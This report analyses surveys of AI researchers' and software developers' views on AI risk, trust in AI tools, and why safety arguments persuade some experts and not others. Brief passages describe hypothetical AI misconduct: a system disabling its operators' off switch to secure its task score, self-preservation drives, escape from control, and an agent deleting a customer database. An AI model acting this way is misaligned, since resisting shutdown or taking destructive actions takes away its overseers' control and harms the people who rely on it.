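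Researchers raised these concerns unprompted, so their answers avoid the main weakness of the lists. The answers show that very few researchers had extinction as their main concern in mid-2024. One wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and went on to blame the people who use much cruder systems for their own benefit.

The 3% figure depends on how the team defined its categories, however. "Alignment and control", the worry that AI systems won't share human values or stay under human control, was a separate category with 4.0% of answers. "Disempowerment" was another, with 1.0%, and the team's example is a fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. Many people would call that an existential risk. An answer could fall into several categories, so the three categories together cover between 4.0% and 8.4% of answers. At 8.4%,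 worries about AI escaping control would rank fourth, ahead of jobs.

Merging categories would raise the share of answers for other topics too. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so harm from the way people use AI ranks first on any reasonable count. The public has the same priorities, judging by the polls in which Americans worried more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone.

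In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers, "Our survey suggests not". She sorted most of the answers and acknowledges that the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story. But her conclusion is stronger than the survey question can support, because respondents could name only one concern. A researcher who was very worried about extinction but slightly more worried about mass unemployment would count as worried about jobs.

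Researchers' main worries differed according to whether they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) was inevitable. Of the researchers, 51% agreed that it was and 24% disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry of 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of those who did not, while hype was the main worry of 2% and 10% respectively. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology. That conclusion fits the researchers' answers about harms better than it fits the majority's belief that AGI is inevitable.

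### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, instead asked researchers for probabilities. It surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 edition, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents, up from 738 the year before. The primary report on the latest edition, from 2024, is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The report's web page incorrectly describes that edition as the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time. The 2023 edition and the UCL survey were both larger.

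The best-known question is how likely progress in AI is to lead one day to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reuses the question and gives the 2023 results. Portfolio gives the 2024 results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
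| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median probability of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |

A median of 5% means that half of respondents gave 5% or more. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%, so it would be misleading to speak of a single "researchers' estimate".

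The median doubled between the two editions, but opinion probably moved much less. The mean rose by only about 2 points. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to the next when a few of them change their answers. In December 2024, 51% of respondents across the three versions of AI Impacts' question gave 10% or more. If two in every hundred respondents had switched from 10% or more to a lower answer, the pooled median would have dropped below 10%. The response rate also fell by a third, so a change in who replied could account for some of the difference.

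Few of these researchers are straightforward pessimists. AI Impacts reported that in 2023, 68% thought human-level AI was more likely to have good results than bad, though nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The same mixture appears in Bao, Calice and Brossard's large ambivalent group. Respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. In December 2024, 34% wanted faster development over the next five years, 34% wanted it slower and 29% preferred the current pace. Many more, 72%, favoured more research on AI safety.

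### Why both findings can be true

A researcher can think AI might destroy humanity and still worry more about something else. Suppose a computer-vision researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will one day destroy or permanently disempower humanity, and is certain that faked videos will mislead voters this year. If someone asks what worries her most, she can sensibly say the videos. The UCL team would have counted her under misinformation, and AI Impacts would have counted her in the half who put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5% or more. If every researcher were like her, the UCL figure would be 0% and the AI Impacts figure would be 100%.

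The AI Impacts respondents hold both views. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10%, but they rated information risks as the greatest concern, much as the UCL respondents and the British public did. Portfolio reports that 83% of them thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, while 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46% of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

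A sceptic can object that people who believed their own 5% would worry about little else. A 5% chance that everyone alive dies means about 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from faked videos. One reply is that the question also covers disempowerment, which some people would survive. Another reply, though a weak one, is that the question sets no deadline, so a respondent might have a distant century in mind. One version did specify the next hundred years, and the median for each version was still 5% or 10%.

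It is more likely that people don't rank worries by multiplying probability by damage, and that many respondents use 5% to mean "I can't rule it out". In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the survey's methods by pointing out that the median was also 5% among researchers who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This does show that committed worriers didn't produce the result. But it also suggests that many of the estimates were quick guesses, because people who had given the subject little thought gave the same median answer as everyone else.

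The AI Impacts surveys are good evidence that most AI researchers don't dismiss an existential catastrophe, but they don't reliably measure how likely one is. Grace says they should be treated as rough estimates. She thinks, rightly, that they matter because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried.

### The dispute over the wording

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In some, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an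 alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risks carefully.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for forecasts as if they had privileged knowledge of the future conceals how uncertain and divided they are.

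Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She later gave a more detailed defence in the *FAQ*. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the extinction question, and asked everyone a separate question about how good or bad the long-run outcome of advanced AI would be. The median answer to each of the four questions was 5% or 10%. Half of the respondents saw a list of everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

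This answers part of the criticism. Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the questions that assume human-level machines, but the best-known extinction question asks only about "future AI advances", and someone who thinks such machines are impossible can answer zero. Varying the wording doesn't address his broader complaint, because every version mentions extinction. Testing that complaint would require a version that describes possible futures of AI without suggesting human extinction. The UCL team's open question comes closest, and hardly anyone who answered it mentioned extinction.

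The wording of questions also appears to affect these respondents' answers. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median date for an even chance was 2042. When it asked when machines could take over every occupation, that date was 2098. The 56-year gap is hard to explain if respondents had firm views. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this sensitivity to framing among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

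Critics also suspect that worried researchers were more willing to reply. AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival, and some researchers recognise its name. Self-selection is a real danger in surveys on this subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% to nearly the same extinction question before the event began.

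AI Impacts took more precautions against a skewed sample than the Harvard organisers could. Its 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and it offered payment (Grace mentions $50 a head) to attract people with no strong interest. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Grace calculates that even if the least worried 5% had dropped out, and the least worried 5% of the remainder had skipped the question, the median would still be 5%. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have been safety specialists.

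The views of the other 85% of invited researchers are still unknown. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't answer emails from strangers asking for more work. She told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract more junior people, and that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Including those conferences would probably have brought in more researchers who prioritize bias and accountability.

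The same problem could affect the UCL survey more. Grace puts its response rate at 4%, counting only the responses analysed, and points out that the UCL team reported no attempt to measure whether non-respondents differed. Each team's views could also have influenced its survey. Grace's project grew out of concern about existential risk, while O'Donovan and colleagues think that public debate pays too much attention to it. Researchers put the same worries first in both surveys, which is reassuring because neither team's views would easily explain that agreement.

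### What researchers think now

Researchers who answered in 2024 had not yet seen the far more capable systems of 2025 and 2026, or the hacking by AI agents in the summer of 2026. The UCL respondent who was not worried about rogue AI wrote two years before the hacking. The UCL list of researchers ends in February 2024, so it leaves out anyone who entered the field later. Even AI Impacts' results were more than 18 months old when they were published.

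Some prominent researchers have become more alarmed. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety specialist, who now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A few such statements can't show whether the average researcher has also become more alarmed.

The newer surveys are smaller or cover a different population. In late 2025 the research group MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative questioned 272 experts from 37 countries over three rounds, letting them see one another's anonymous reasoning and revise their answers. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Their threshold for a catastrophe was much lower than AI Impacts',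 at losses of more than $100 billion or a million deaths, which is partly why the results sound far more pessimistic. The panel also included policy advisers as well as AI researchers. When the experts named their top three concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power and 22.1% disinformation. Misuse was therefore still prominent, though the emphasis had shifted somewhat from crime and propaganda to weapons.

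The news site Cybernews ran the most recent poll of researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, after the summer's incidents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Most respondents still thought the main dangers were how people use AI and its effects on society, and 48.5% expected its long-term effect on humanity to be good. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, says that more than half favoured slowing or stopping that development.

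That 40% is compatible with a large change in opinion since December 2024, when 34% preferred a slower pace, and with no change at all. Cybernews had only 103 respondents, so the margin of error would be about 9 points even if they were a random sample, and the questions differed.

Employees of the leading AI companies are missing from most of this evidence. AI Impacts draws its sample from conferences where these companies publish less and less, and its team thinks their employees are probably under-represented. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, has released filmed interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly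 of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and says safety staff are over-represented among them.

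## How does daily use of AI tools shape what software developers think?

Most software developers now use AI tools, many of them every day, and few trust the output without checking it. Regular users trust the tools more than occasional users, though some may use them more because they already trusted them. Trust in the tools is a poor guide to how many developers fear a catastrophe. A developer who sees her coding assistant fail every day may conclude that AI is too weak to threaten anyone, or that companies are putting faulty systems in charge of important work.

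### Use and trust since 2024

Stack Overflow first asked about AI tools in 2023, when 44% of respondents used them, according to its article *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). The table draws on that article and the results pages for the last two surveys, Stack Overflow (2025) and Stack Overflow (2026). The 2024 trust figure comes from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, and the 2024 distrust figure comes from Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). The 2026 usage figure comes from Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026).

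| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% | 83% (new question) |
| Favourable view of using them | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Unfavourable view of using them | 6% | 20% | 22% |
| Trust the accuracy of the output | 43% | 33% | New answer options |
| Distrust the accuracy of the output | 31% | 46% | New answer options |

News reports often give 84% for use in 2025, a figure that includes the 5% of respondents who only planned to start. Published figures for trust also differ. In 2025, 3.1% of respondents highly trusted the accuracy of AI output and 29.6% somewhat trusted it, for a total of 33%. But Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports a fall in trust from 40% to 29%. Most likely, someone left out the respondents who highly trust AI and dropped the decimal from 29.6%. Leaving out the equivalent group in 2024 would turn 43% into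 about 40%, which matches the earlier figure in that report. The 2026 results page gives 31% for 2025.

Other widely quoted numbers from the 2025 survey are wrong. Stack Overflow asked when people would still turn to a human for help in a future where AI could do most coding, and 75% chose "When I don't trust AI's answers". The press release reported this as three-quarters of users who "don't trust AI answers", but someone who trusts AI nearly all the time could choose that option. The blog post also swapped the percentages for two frustrations. The correct figures are 66% for solutions that are "almost right, but not quite" and 45% for debugging AI-written code taking longer.

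Stack Overflow says that a new neutral option in 2025 shifted some answers, so trust may have fallen slightly less than the table shows. The new option can't explain much of the drop, though, because about a quarter of respondents in 2024 had already chosen neither trust nor distrust. A neutral option should also have reduced distrust, which instead rose by 15 points.

A change in who answered is a better explanation. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI in 2025, compared with 30% of weekly users. Since 47.1% of respondents used AI daily and 17.7% weekly, trust among these regular users was about

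(47.1 × 49% + 17.7 × 30%) / (47.1 + 17.7) ≈ 44%

That is almost the same as the 43% for 2024. For the overall figure to be 33%, only about 12% of the other respondents can have trusted AI, and that group included the 16% of respondents who had no plans to use it.

Non-users may not have made up the same share of answers in 2024. That year 24% of respondents neither used AI tools nor planned to, yet only 6% of the answers about using them were unfavourable, which suggests that non-users were less likely to answer that question. If most of them didn't answer the trust question either, much of the ten-point fall came from counting more non-users, and regular users' trust may have hardly changed.

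### What the 2026 survey asked instead

Stack Overflow changed several survey questions in 2026. Through 2025, it asked whether people used AI tools in their "development process". Our World in Data explains that it now asks about "your role at work" and lets respondents tick each kind of tool they use. A developer who never uses AI on her code but uses a chatbot to draft emails to colleagues could therefore answer no in 2025 and yes in 2026.

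The trust question changed more. Respondents now choose the circumstances in which they trust AI output.

| When respondents trust AI output | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
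| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up every answer that expresses some trust, gets 87%, and calls this "a huge increase from 31% last year". The comparison doesn't work because a developer who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. Nearly half of respondents trust output they can easily verify, which is largely confidence in their own checking. Counting only those who trust AI for many tasks gives 23%, and counting only those who would rely on it for important decisions gives 7%. The old figure of 33% falls between 7% and 87%, so these two surveys can't show whether trust rose or fell.

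TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* draws the opposite conclusion from the same data, saying the 2026 survey found "growing distrust in AI". A Japanese report, @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026), is more careful and describes a subtler picture than the falling trust of earlier years.

Few developers completely trust AI, however pollsters ask about it. In 2025, 3% of Stack Overflow's survey respondents highly trusted AI's accuracy. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports a survey published in January 2026 by Sonar, which sells software for checking code. Of the more than 1,100 developers surveyed, all of whom had used AI at work, 4% fully trusted AI-generated code to work correctly. The other 96% include people who trust the code a good deal, so the figure makes distrust look more common than it is.

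Overall opinion steadied in 2026, but supporters became more enthusiastic. The share with a very favourable view of using AI rose from 23% to 32%. Some of this rise could come from rewording the next answer down from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", which makes the top answer more attractive to anyone who likes the tools without reservation.

The samples also differ. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports 49,009 responses to Stack Overflow's survey between 29 May and 23 June 2025, and Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports 30,903 between 23 June and 5 August 2026. Stack Overflow also lengthened the questionnaire from 62 questions to 103. Only 46% of respondents answered the trust question in 2026, compared with 68% in 2025, and people who find AI tiresome may have been more likely to stop early.

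Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells access to its archive of human-written answers as a way to make AI more trustworthy, and AI tools take visitors away from its site. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions. The company stresses that 93% think it is at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources. That figure is probably accurate, since few people would call sources unimportant, but it also helps the company sell access to its archive.

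### Does using AI make developers trust it?

In the 2025 figures, daily users trust AI more than weekly users do, by 19 points. In February 2026, Stack Overflow surveyed almost 900 of its users about learning, using questions it designed with OpenAI. Lack of trust in the results was the main obstacle to learning with AI for both groups, named by 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users.

As with the public, the gap may exist because people who distrust AI avoid it. That explanation is weaker for developers, though, because many of them can't freely choose whether to use AI, since their employer may expect it. Adaptavist, a software consultancy, surveyed 1,000 developers in Europe and the United States, and ITPro's *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’* reports that 44% of those in mid-career would remove AI from the workplace if they could. Yet around 82%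 of all respondents regularly set several agents to work on one task. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as finding a bug, changing the code and running the tests.) So some developers who would rather be rid of AI must be using it heavily.

In 2025, developers' trust in AI's accuracy varied far more by country than by experience. Among developers with more than ten years' experience, 31% trusted it, compared with 34% of those in their first five years and 37% of people still learning to code. Among the ten countries with the most respondents, trust ranged from 56% in India to 22% in Germany, with Ukraine at 41%, the United States at 28% and the United Kingdom at 23%. A change in the mix of countries surveyed could therefore change the worldwide average even if no developer's opinion changed.

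The kind of work probably shapes opinion too, because AI's output is easier to check in some tasks than in others. A programmer can compile code and run tests on it, but she can't test whether an email to a difficult client strikes the right tone. Ardan Labs, a software consultancy, reports that about 75% of respondents to the 2026 survey found AI useful for writing code and 73% for debugging and improving it. Only 35% found it useful for communication.

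Controlled experiments have also produced conflicting results. Libnanews describes trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, which gave a random selection of 4,867 developers access to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Those who used it completed an estimated 26% more tasks a week. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in early 2025 that AI tools slowed 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in large projects that they had known for five years on average. Both studies predate the agents of 2026, but they suggest that developers can honestly disagree about how good the tools are because some write new programs and others maintain large old ones.

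### Two conclusions from an unreliable tool

A developer whose AI assistant repeatedly calls functions that don't exist has good reason to distrust its output, but what she concludes about AI risk also depends on her other beliefs.

A developer who uses AI tools every day may decide that a catastrophe is implausible because the tools are weak. She might argue that a program that can't keep track of a medium-sized project will not outwit the human race. She has seen thousands of its answers and knows that confident, fluent prose can hide an elementary mistake, so she has much more evidence than someone who has only read about AI in a newspaper.

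Her argument has two weaknesses. First, AI systems can be poor at one task and excellent at another, so failure in her codebase does not prove failure elsewhere. Second, most warnings of catastrophe concern future systems. She would need a reason to think that progress will stop, and the failures of current tools don't provide one.

She may instead decide that deployment is dangerous because the tools fail. On this view, AI can do harm without great intelligence if it has permission to act and an employer has stopped checking its work. For example, an agent can delete a customer database because it misread an instruction. Prashanth Chandrasekar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, similarly told TechRadar that as agents become more autonomous, developers' scepticism "now acts as a critical safeguard".

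The usual objection is that all software fails, and that engineers have long known how to limit the damage. They test changes, release them to a few users first, and keep backups, so most errors stay small. A developer could accept that AI makes many mistakes and still think ordinary precautions are enough, particularly to prevent anything as large as an existential catastrophe.

That objection is weaker if people hand over more work as the tools improve, because a more reliable tool can then cause more accidents. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 5% of tasks and a developer gives it ten tasks a week. She can expect one serious mistake every two weeks. If a better agent errs in only 1% of tasks but she gives it 200 a week, she can expect two serious mistakes a week, and she has less time to check each task.

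It is hard to tell from the large surveys how many developers hold either view. The AI section of Stack Overflow's 2025 survey covered accuracy, complex tasks, privacy, cost and company rules, but had no question about catastrophe or loss of control. Someone who thinks AI is harmless and someone who thinks it could end civilisation might both answer that they "somewhat distrust" its output.

Developers are cautious in how they use AI, but we can't tell why from their behaviour alone. In 2025, 76% of those who answered had no plans to use AI for deployment and monitoring, which means releasing software and watching over it while customers depend on it. In 2026, only 20% used AI to deploy, operate or repair live systems, while 67% used it to write code in areas they already knew. Developers would behave this way whether they thought AI was dangerous in the wrong place or merely incompetent.

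Developers also don't always check AI-written code carefully, even when they distrust it. In Sonar's survey, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, yet only 48% always checked AI-written code before committing it to the project's permanent record. Deadline pressure may be one reason, as 38% said AI-written code took more work to review than human-written code. The survey also found that 58% used AI in work on mission-critical services, though writing code for such a service is less risky than letting an agent run it, since colleagues can still review the code.

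### Have better agents changed minds?

Developers took up agents quickly. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey 31% used them, and in a smaller survey in April 2026 59% did. JetBrains, which makes programming software, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least once a week and 68% used them daily, according to @IT's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地* (2026). JetBrains has its own reasons to publicise AI, and its respondents may differ from Stack Overflow's, but use this high would be unlikely if most developers had rejected the tools.

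Opinions of the tools' ability seem to have risen as well. In 2025, 30% of Stack Overflow's respondents rated AI good or very good at complex tasks, and 40% rated it bad or very poor. In a later JetBrains report on 28,945 developers, summarised in IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), 60% of those with one or two years' experience thought AI's solutions were somewhat or clearly better than their own, as did 47% of those with 16 years or more. The questions and respondents differed, so these figures don't measure a change. Still, it is harder to argue that the tools are too weak when almost half of veteran developers think AI's solutions are better than their own.

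These developers have not necessarily become afraid. A programmer who watches an agent do good work all day, and stop when she tells it to, might reasonably feel safer than before. Or she might worry for the first time, because she has lost her old reason for dismissing the warnings. Finding out which reaction is more common would require asking the same developers about catastrophic risk before and after they started using agents. Comparing Stack Overflow's 2025 and 2026 surveys can't answer this, and the 2026 survey also overlapped with that summer's hacking incidents.

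Developers still have to check AI output, even as the tools improve. In the JetBrains report, 76% of regular AI users said they worked faster, but 58% of developers spent more time reviewing AI output and 42% spent more time correcting or rewriting it. Nearly seven in ten of Adaptavist's respondents said overseeing agents had become an explicit part of their job. Libnanews reports that Uber gives agents more than 70% of its requests for code changes and still plans for human approval. A company can delegate most of its code changes to agents without much trust in their output if it has people to catch the mistakes.

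### Jobs and company rules

Developers are among the workers most exposed to AI, but relatively few say in Stack Overflow's surveys that it threatens their jobs. In 2025, 64% saw no threat, down from 68% in 2024. In 2026, 17% worried that AI might replace them, according to TechRadar. Employed Americans seemed more worried about their own jobs in Quinnipiac's March poll, although the question was different and the poll covered only one country.

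Other surveys suggest more anxiety. State of Devs 2026 gathered 5,463 responses between 5 July and 5 September. According to *« C'est une période incertaine pour les développeurs »* (2026), a French report on the results, 26% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that they would have to change career within five years for reasons beyond their control. AI is only one possible reason, since the industry has also had layoffs. Nearly half of Adaptavist's respondents thought AI was making software development a less attractive career.

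The State of Devs respondents were also more divided about AI itself. The French report gives the share with negative feelings as 42%, but its own counts give 39%, with 50% positive and 11% neutral. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, only 22% were negative. Stack Overflow asked about using AI tools at work, whereas State of Devs seems to have asked about AI more broadly, and a developer can enjoy using an assistant while resenting what AI is doing to the profession. About 46% of State of Devs respondents disagreed that AI had been good for their state of mind. Developers who report a negative view of AI may therefore be thinking of their own workload or finances rather than of danger to other people.

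Many developers encounter safety measures as limits on the tools they can use. In a 2025 survey, 28% agreed that strict rules from their company's IT or security staff kept them from using AI agents, while 41% disagreed. Such rules usually exist to protect the company's data and systems, and developers broadly share that concern. In the same survey, 81% were worried about security and privacy when using agents, and 87% about accuracy. They fear leaked passwords, exposed customer records and wrong answers. A developer who hears that an AI product is "safe" may well think this means her company's code won't leak, when the speaker meant that the system won't help anyone build a weapon and won't escape its operators' control.

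## Why do the same safety arguments persuade some technical readers and not others?

Technical readers who reject warnings of an AI catastrophe mostly disagree with those who issue them on four points: how soon very capable AI will arrive, whether it will pursue goals, whether people will be able to switch it off, and whether a danger that has never occurred should be assigned a probability. Sceptics also know fewer AI safety terms, but there is only weak evidence that this lack of knowledge makes them sceptical. Several of the four disagreements stem from different views of what counts as evidence. Some readers treat a careful thought experiment about future machines as a reason to worry, while others want to see the problem in an existing system.

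### Nine statements about AI

Field designed his survey of 111 experts to find out what sceptics object to. He used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from transcripts of 42 interviews that Vael Gates had conducted with AI researchers, then turned the most common objections into nine statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns give mean ratings.

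| Statement (shortened) | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may deserve moral concern for their own welfare | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
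| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

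The column for safety researchers appears to average answers from seven people, because every mean in it is a whole number divided by seven. By the same test, the industry column appears to average answers from 14. If one safety researcher had changed one answer by a point, the group's mean would have changed by 0.14, so only the large gaps are worth interpreting.

Safety researchers and academics differed by 1.7 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated and by 1.6 on whether people can always turn AI off. They differed by less than 0.4 on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, and both groups leaned towards agreeing that they will. Many academics may therefore accept that advanced AI will tend to protect itself and still expect people to cope with it.

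The industry respondents were the most inclined to call the risks overstated, but also the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. Their difference from the safety researchers on the second point is far too small to mean much in groups of this size.

### Tools and agents

Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch AI off, and they wanted AGI sooner. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". He contrasts it with "AI as an uncontrollable agent", held by people who expect AIs to develop self-preservation drives and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Respondents who wanted AGI "soon" rated the statement that people can always switch AI off at 3.4 on average, while those who thought nobody should ever build AGI rated it at 1.8.

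Field's evidence doesn't show that these outlooks divide experts into two polarised camps, as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI risk and economic growth, describes them. Correlations between statements would look much the same if experts were spread along a continuum between the two outlooks, with most near the middle. Academics rated the "tools without goals" statement 3.09 on average, almost exactly neutral. The many ambivalent scientists in Bao, Calice and Brossard's survey don't fit neatly into either camp.

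### Does unfamiliarity cause scepticism?

Field also asked how well respondents knew AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Suppose a system scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 for failing, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. Its expected score is at most 0.9. Disabling the switch raises that maximum to 1, whether the task is to prove a theorem or to sell shoes.

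According to Field's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but his own table shows that at least 37% had. The other 63% combines those who had never heard of the term with those who had only heard of it, so the true figure is higher than 37% if anyone chose "heard of it". The 21% are the people who said they knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it.

Even the correct figure measures only whether respondents know the term. Half of them agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, so some must have met the idea under another name or worked it out for themselves.

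Field found that people who knew the safety terms worried more, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* repeats this as an established result. But the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

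Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. That 26-point gap is larger than the margin of error of about 17 points. However, the familiar group contained only about 26 people and probably included all seven safety researchers, none of whom can have agreed, given their mean response of 1.29. Without them, about four of the remaining 19 agreed, or 21%. The gap then falls to 20 points and the margin of error rises to about 21, so chance could explain the remaining difference.

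A rival explanation is that worried people seek out the literature, and some of them become safety researchers. Someone who already fears that AI will escape control has a reason to read about scalable oversight, and perhaps to apply for an AI safety fellowship, while a colleague who finds the idea far-fetched has less reason to do either. This would produce Field's correlation even if the literature had never changed anyone's mind.

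Some readers may also know the arguments and reject them. Of the respondents who knew about instrumental convergence, 29% still expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of those who did not. The first group was so small that the 12-point difference could be due to chance. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could use Field's argument about gaps in knowledge to discredit them too.

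The ignorance theory also fits poorly with AI Impacts' finding that researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median estimate of the risk as everyone else. Unfamiliarity surely explains some scepticism, since nobody can be persuaded by an argument they have never heard, but Field's survey can't show how much of the scepticism it explains.

### What a short reading changed

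An experiment can separate these explanations because the researcher decides who reads what. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts and asked them to rate the nine statements before and after reading it.

One text was an excerpt from "Of Myths and Moonshine" by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. In it, he explains why a machine with badly chosen goals could be dangerous. Another came from Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning that deals largely with other technologies. The third was from "Situational Awareness", in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, vividly describes rapid progress in the next few years. As a baseline, some respondents read a WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI. The article did not mention AGI or extinction.

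Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing. Texts backed by an expert's authority did slightly better than alarming scenarios or the news article, but Aschenbrenner's dramatic text and WIRED's ordinary reporting drew similar responses. Across the experiment, respondents became slightly less likely to call the risks overstated and slightly more likely to say researchers should be concerned, but these changes were not statistically significant.

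The lack of movement may simply mean that the experiment was too small, though Field takes it as a sign that experts hold firm, coherent worldviews. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Assuming a plausible correlation of 0.8 between a person's ratings before and after, the average change would have to differ by more than about 0.4 points between two texts to be distinguishable from chance. Field could therefore have failed to detect a text that closed about a quarter of the gap between academics and safety researchers on whether the risks are overstated. A reading of less than five minutes also doesn't test what a thorough knowledge of the literature would do.

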